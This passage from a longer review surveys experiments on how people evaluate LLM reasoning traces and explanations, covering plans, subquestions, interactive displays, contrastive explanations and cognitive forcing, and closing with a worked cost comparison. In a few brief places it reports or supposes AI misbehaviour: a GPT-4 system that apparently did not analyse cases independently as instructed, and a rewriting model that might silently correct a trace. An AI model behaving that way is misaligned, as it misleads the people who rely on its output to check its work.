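A plan could help readers by showing what each step is for, and subquestions could divide the work into pieces that are easier to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested both ideas on 50 people from courses at Oregon State University. GPT-5 answered school mathematics problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in the six formats listed in the table below. The researchers kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in every format, so that no format would look better just because its answer was right.

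For nine of these problems, the researchers inserted one wrong calculation or false premise at a known step. Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each version, they could pick the faulty step, report no error, or say they couldn't tell. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Chose it as most helpful | Detected the error | Located the error | False alarms |
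|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Subquestions answered in order | 11 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
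| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. "Detected" and "false alarms" include people who said they couldn't tell, while "located" includes only people who picked a step.

Plain steps scored marginally lowest on detecting errors but best on locating them, most clearly against plans. A Fisher exact test comparing plain steps with plans on location gives p ≈ .004, although it treats every response as independent and ignores the number of formats one could compare. The lead over subquestions is much less certain: among readers who named a step, one of 22 chose the wrong one with plain steps and two of 21 did with subquestions. If the count includes people who missed the error or couldn't place it, readers located 88% of errors with plain steps, 73% with subquestions and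 50% with plans. The differences in false alarms amount to two or three responses.

Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning supports verification better than the planned and decomposed formats people prefer. Their data support this reasonably well for locating errors in plans, but only weakly for subquestions. One possible reason errors are harder to locate with plans is that each operation appears twice, once in the plan and once in the solution. A plan for the tile problem might include "multiply the number of tiles by their size in feet", and the solution would then carry out that multiplication. A reader who sees that this is wrong may not know which of the two steps to mark as the error.

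Detection was probably so high because participants saw the same problem six times. Anyone who had read an error-free version could notice that a later one differed, a comparison ordinary users can't make. The researchers also tested the formats slightly differently, inserting errors into the factual questions only for subquestions and templates.

The preference for structure was also modest, with 13 votes for plans and 11 for plain steps. On more specific questions, participants most often named plain steps as the easiest format for detecting errors (16 of 50) and subquestions as the easiest for locating them (13). They most often chose plans for confidence in deciding whether to trust the reasoning (16), which is worrying given the low score for locating errors in plans. A survey of users' favourite formats would not have revealed this problem.

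Developers can also train a model to structure its trace. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, reason, answer, and then rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Another language model judged these traces easier to read than ordinary ones. The study did not test readability with people, and the results for plans are a good reason to do so.

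The list of facts looks more promising than the plan. When a planted hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, the models trained this way were more likely to mention the hint. On school mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model mentioned it 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on ordinary traces. A list of facts could also help with the tile problem if it reminded the reader that a tile has an area by describing each one as 6 inches by 6 inches.

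### The same steps in a different display

GPT-5 wrote a separate solution for each of Lim and colleagues' formats, so the solutions differed in wording as well as structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on the screen. They had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text. The other three used interactive displays that showed the problem and its key numbers beside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour. One display presented the reasoning as text, one as lines resembling a computer program, and one as a graph with arrows between quantities.

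| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from each other, and none saved a significant amount of time.

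The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. Someone who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. A display could therefore raise this score just by making people more suspicious. The second column is more convincing, because being suspicious isn't enough to identify the wrong step. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

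A graph of the faulty tile solution would have arrows to "area" from "200 tiles" and "0.5 feet", with no box for the area of a tile. A reader might notice the missing box more easily than a missing sentence. But the interactive displays combined several features, so the benefit may have come from a simpler one, such as the list of key numbers.

Colour can also make people too ready to accept an answer. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", tested highlighting the facts in a model's reasoning that come from the question. People who saw the highlights judged answers in nearly 25% less time than people who saw plain reasoning. They judged right answers more accurately (84.5% against 78.8%) but wrong answers less accurately, at 54.8%. In the tile problem, the highlights would mark the correctly copied 10, 20 and 6 inches, but not the faulty multiplication. Zhou and colleagues'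 students may have avoided this effect because they saw so many errors that they learned to expect them.

Long traces create a different problem, because much of the text may come after the model has found its answer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek R1 traces in which checking and refinement took up 65% of the steps for a mathematics problem and 88% for a reading question. Its software uses a second model to group the steps into phases and summarise each one. Readers can open a phase to see the original lines. One version shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

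Eighteen people used the two displays and the raw trace, each with a different problem. With the displays, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy (a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw trace) and tended to report less effort. All but one preferred a display to the raw trace, although neither display saved significant time.

The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the raw trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that they left almost no room for improvement. In one, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and most adults can work out the total without reading a trace. The experiment is therefore evidence that such displays help people describe what a model did, but it doesn't establish whether they help people catch its mistakes. Labels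 on the phases could even hide a mistake. In the tile problem, a heading such as "Verification" would make the repeated multiplication look like an independent check.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interface designed for finding errors. It labels each step by type, highlights uncertain steps and links them to the earlier steps they refer to, and shows how errors spread through the trace. This could save readers a lot of searching, but only if the software identifies errors accurately. Readers would waste time on sound steps that were wrongly marked, and they might assume that a step with an unmarked mistake had been checked and found correct.

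### Text for the model and text for the reader

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning that is best for training a model is also easy for people to read. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlapped in time, using four kinds of reasoning text:

- full traces from DeepSeek R1
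- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- post-hoc explanations by GPT-4o-mini
- short, correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts

Training on the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's traces were among the least useful. Separate groups of 25 people each read and rated five examples of one kind of text, and their ratings nearly reversed that order. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave the R1 traces 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. People also rated the R1 traces highest for mental demand and frustration.

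Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve models and writing separate explanations for users. Their results are a good reason not to make a raw trace the main thing a user sees. They are weaker evidence for replacing it with a separate explanation, because participants rated the text and did not have to decide whether an answer was right. In the experiment with engineering-exam problems, people also rated traces as unhelpful, but they told right answers from wrong ones at least as well with traces as with any other text.

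Rewriting can also remove what a reader needs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations from a prompt that described the answer as correct, which was true in this experiment, but a chatbot's maker can't know that in advance. With the same instruction, a model given the tile problem would probably write a smooth argument for 100 square feet. The prompt for the summaries set a limit of fewer than 100 words, which is enough for the tile calculation but would force cuts in a longer one.

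A sensible compromise is to remove the false starts and repetition but keep the numbers and operations. "200 tiles × 0.5 feet = 100 square feet" is short, and a careful reader can still spot the mismatch in units. The program's traces, which were brief and built from specific facts, suggest that people like this kind of text. However, a model that rewrites a trace may also correct it without marking the change. It could then show 200 × 0.25 = 50 above an answer of 100, and the reader would not know what mistake had produced the 100. A link to the full trace would let readers look it up.

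### Addressing the answer a person was likely to choose

Most explanations list the reasons for the AI's answer, including reasons the reader already knows. A contrastive explanation covers only the differences between the answer and an alternative the reader probably had in mind, so it should be shorter and focus on what the reader misunderstood.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the explanation, many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates because it does more for flexibility, even though resistance training may build more muscle.

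To predict the likely human choice, the researchers collected unaided choices from online workers and fitted a simple model to them. The model scored each exercise on its intensity, the goals it served and whether it suited the character's preferences. The alternative was the exercise with the highest score other than the AI's own suggestion. The system then compared the two exercises on each factor, using weights learned from an expert's choices:

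advantage on a factor = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Factors with a positive result are reasons for the AI's choice, and those with a negative result are points to concede. Factors with a result of zero don't appear. GPT-4 turned the remaining factors into sentences.

The analysis covered 628 people, who answered five questions alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone. After adjustment for their first five answers, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations (p = .02) and 32% for those who had never had AI help. People whose explanations made the contrast with a randomly chosen exercise got 41% right. This suggests that predicting the right alternative matters, but the difference between 47% and 41% was only marginally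 significant (p = .09).

The comparison with no AI somewhat favors the groups with AI help because, according to the paper, the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise only from those groups. The comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations doesn't have this problem. Its result also fits the nutrition experiments, in which people learned little from a fact shown beside a recommendation. In this study, people learned more even though the recommendation stayed on the screen, perhaps because the explanation addressed a mistake they were about to make.

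Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while people had the AI's help. Accuracy was 56%, compared with 58% for one-sided explanations, and both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. This may be partly because of how the researchers produced those suggestions. When the AI had to be wrong, it recommended the exercise people were most likely to choose by mistake and compared it with their next most likely mistake, so neither option was correct. Similarly, in the tile example, the contrastive explanation supports 100 over 200 and never mentions 50. A reader who had counted 200 tiles would learn something true but still end up with a wrong answer.

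The effect could be worse for someone who had correctly worked out 50, because a system that tailored its contrast to that answer would have to present correct work as a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that used each person's own choice as the alternative, and people still followed 59% of the wrong suggestions. The researchers suspect that an argument against a person's own choice is especially persuasive.

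A two-sided explanation also includes an argument against the AI's answer, though some researchers call both kinds "contrastive". In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged 87% of claims correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right, compared with 61% when they had no evidence. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than chance. According to Buçinca and colleagues, explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced overreliance in that setting. In the engineering-exam experiment, the group with two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers.

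These experiments did not compare contrastive and two-sided explanations directly, but their results suggest different uses for each. A contrastive explanation suits teaching, provided the system is reliable enough that its answers are usually worth learning. A two-sided explanation is better when the reader has to decide whether to accept an answer that may be wrong.

The value of a two-sided explanation depends heavily on how specific the objection is. A reader who sees "Four of these tiles fit in one square foot" can go straight to 200 ÷ 4 = 50, while one who sees "The tiles may have been miscounted" would check a part of the solution that is right. A model that can produce the first objection may also be able to correct its answer before showing it, so the wrong answers that reach users may often come with objections of the second kind.

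## When to show the reasoning and when to show the answer

If someone calculates that a bathroom floor covers 50 square feet and an AI system then answers 100, they have a reason to look for a mistake, but they may never do the calculation if they see the AI's answer first. Designers can therefore change how people use an explanation, without rewording it, by controlling when it appears and what people do beforehand.

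### Making people think before they accept

A designer who shows the answer and the reasoning together relies on people to check one against the other. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely do this case by case, because it takes effort, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. They propose cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision and make people think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

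The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful reader could notice that the main source of carbohydrates was missing.

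The researchers tested three kinds of forcing. People either chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Other people worked without AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence.

| | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
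| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage when people saw them immediately, and forcing undid a little under half of it. The evidence is weaker for the whole decision, which also required choosing a replacement. People followed the AI's entire wrong swap 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, but the difference was not significant.

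Forcing did not make people more accurate overall, which suggests a hidden cost. The AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, so:

accuracy on all meals = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

Solving this for the ingredient choice gives an accuracy of about 72% when the AI's suggestion was correct and people saw it at once, and 67% with forcing. These figures are rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but they imply that forcing led people to follow less of the AI's correct advice as well as less of its wrong advice.

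People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs and reported most results for them together. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence for forcing in general, but not for any one design.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Asking people to decide first is meant to have them consider alternatives while their minds are still open. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical article, predicts that a supportive explanation narrows people's thinking most when they read it before forming their own judgment. Someone who has already thought of other possibilities can compare the AI's answer with them.

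Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite effect on overreliance. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made their own prediction first. Some people in each half also saw which three facts about the student best fitted the AI's prediction. Deciding first multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (p = .001) and raised the average time for the study from 13.8 to 16.4 minutes. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

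The researchers suggest that people who had spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's view afterwards. But their related study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that among 283 people who all decided first, those who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. The increase in overreliance is therefore hard to explain. It was also measured on only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, so it may not hold for other students' records.

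The kind of mistake may partly explain the conflict with the meal experiment. A person who studies the picture of a meal before seeing the AI's suggestion can spot an ingredient the AI missed. A student's grades and debts may fit either outcome, so studying them first gives less protection. Spillner and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had decided first.

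In the related study, people saw the AI's reasons after making a first choice, and they spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those tested missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so the test shows how little people read when they expect no surprise.

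When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched to right answers 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3%. These people had chosen their own answer first, but doing so did not help them judge the argument against it.

In a medical trial, it made little overall difference whether doctors consulted an AI model from the start or only after writing down their own diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial, in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. When doctors had decided first, the system compared their assessment with its own and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed.

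| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Seconds per case | 631 | 688 |

Neither difference was significant. Doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026). The AI did better than the doctors did without it, so any reluctance to follow its advice was likely to lower their scores.

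The trial also found a risk in telling a model what you think before asking for its view. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it didn't. A second opinion that starts from the first one is less useful as a check. It would be safer to record the person's decision but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own answer.

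Deciding first might also help people learn, but in the nutrition experiments it did not produce the extra learning that came from leaving out the recommendation.

### Help on request or only after a disagreement

A button that reveals the AI's advice is meant to let confident people work alone and uncertain people get help. But uncertain people may also be the least able to tell whether the advice is good.

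Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this by asking people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time helped them. In the first experiment, the AI's verdict was always visible for some pairs, while for others the 80 participants had to press a key to see it. They pressed the key for only 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice.

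Overall accuracy was nearly the same whether people got help on request or always saw the AI's verdict. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with help on request (p = .049). When it was wrong, they tended to do better, but the difference wasn't significant. People who asked for the verdict usually followed it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct advice.

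In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the AI had found the two faces. They asked for it on 12.6% of the pairs, and on those pairs they agreed with the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for the score when they doubt the verdict. A percentage is a poor substitute for reasoning, so people might respond differently to a written argument. Sun and colleagues compared instant, delayed and on-demand written rationales, but their groups were too small to settle the question.

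In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the verdict always visible. For other pairs, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all decisions.

| | Verdict always visible | Verdict only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
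| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The paper concludes that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to disregard more correct advice. That describes the first experiment fairly well, although the reduction in overreliance there was uncertain. It doesn't describe the third, where people rejected correct verdicts less often when they saw them only after a disagreement, and the share of decisions that matched the AI's mistakes rose from 2.12% to 2.82% (0.90 + 1.92).

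Overreliance appeared to fall from 2.12% to 0.90%, largely because the interface showed the AI's verdict only to people whose own answer differed from it. Anyone who made the same mistake as the AI never saw its advice and so could not count as accepting it. These people were also falsely reassured, because they knew a blank screen meant the AI agreed with them.

An interface could avoid this by showing reasons in some cases where the person and the AI agree. But many people would probably skip reasons for an answer they already agreed with.

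### Explanations with a piece missing

A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to supply it. A finished argument asks only for agreement, while a gap requires the reader to do a step. In the greatest-common-divisor problem, the interface might show:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + __  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader who fills in 21 has checked the second division and seen why the last line contains that number.

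*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on partial explanations, with 264 and 210 people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) lists both partial and contrastive explanations as approaches that reduce overreliance and in some cases support learning without lowering immediate accuracy. Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance in the exercise experiment, so the evidence for reduced overreliance comes from partial explanations.

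The position of the gap affects whether readers find the mistake. In the faulty tile solution, "200 tiles × __ = area in square feet" would make a reader think about the area of a tile, and probably discover the mistake. A gap in "10 × __ = 200 tiles" would make the reader confirm a correct step, and might increase their confidence in the wrong answer. Designers won't know in advance where the mistake is, so they must put gaps at steps where mistakes are common or have serious consequences.

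A related design shows the full reasoning and asks people questions about it. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than people who got no questions. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore overstated. People who answered "what if" questions had the highest rate of overreliance of the four groups, although people considered those questions more helpful. The questions made no significant difference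 to the effort people reported.

A further analysis, adjusted for individual differences, points in the opposite direction. People who looked for assumptions had 0.45 times the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with those who got no questions (p = .002). The same analysis also found faulty drafts easier to judge than sound ones, although they were harder in the unadjusted results. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong judgments. Until this is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence for or against such questions.

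Designers can also have the person write the reasoning and the AI add to it. *AI help me think but for myself* compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in an investment task. Building on people's own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with how they were thinking, but recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas.

### A choice between two interfaces

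Since most of these designs reduce one kind of mistake but increase another, a designer has to compare the harm each kind does. This is easy to get wrong when there are only two possible answers. At passport control, an officer who rejects a correct verdict of "different people" lets in an impostor, just like one who accepts a wrong verdict of "same person". The greater scepticism towards AI that Kokje and colleagues suggest for such high-risk settings can therefore also let impostors in. The designer has to consider whether the officer's final decision is right and, if it is wrong, whether it lets someone in or keeps someone out.

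Accepting and rejecting advice have clearly different consequences when rejection leads to another check. Suppose a company uses an AI to draft answers to customers' tax questions. A clerk either sends each draft or passes the question to a specialist, who is always right and costs $40 per question. Correcting a wrong answer after it reaches a customer costs $200.

The company is choosing between two interfaces. One shows the draft and its reasoning at once, and clerks using it send 60% of the wrong drafts and pass on 5% of the right ones. The other makes clerks note their own answer first. They then send 40% of the wrong drafts and pass on 12% of the right ones, and each question takes 20 seconds longer. A clerk's time costs $30 an hour. These figures are invented.

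If the AI is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 questions, the results are:

| Per 1,000 questions | Draft and reasoning at once | Clerk answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts sent | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong drafts passed to a specialist | 40 | 60 |
| Right drafts passed to a specialist | 45 | 108 |
| Cost of wrong answers | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of specialists | $3,400 | $6,720 |
| Cost of extra time | – | $167 |
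| Total | $15,400 | $14,887 |

Having clerks answer first saves $513, even though it prevents only 20 wrong acceptances and adds 63 wrong rejections. Each wrong acceptance costs five times as much as a referral, which is just enough to offset the larger number of wrong rejections.

The result reverses if the AI improves. If it is wrong on only 50 questions (5%) and the clerks' rates stay the same, answering first prevents 10 wrong answers, worth $2,000. But it sends 76.5 more questions to specialists, at a cost of $3,060, and still takes the extra time. The two interfaces break even when the AI is wrong about 8.5% of the time. If a wrong answer costs $2,000 instead of $200, however, answering first is much cheaper even at the 5% error rate.

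In general, the slower interface is worth using if:

wrong acceptances prevented × cost of each > extra referrals × cost of each + cost of the extra time

If answering first increases overreliance, as it did with the student records, the left side is negative. The slower interface could then be worth using only if it reduced referrals. The company would therefore have to measure the clerks' rates on its own questions. With 100 wrong drafts per interface, a measured difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points. If 10% of drafts are wrong, getting 100 wrong ones would take 1,000 questions per interface.
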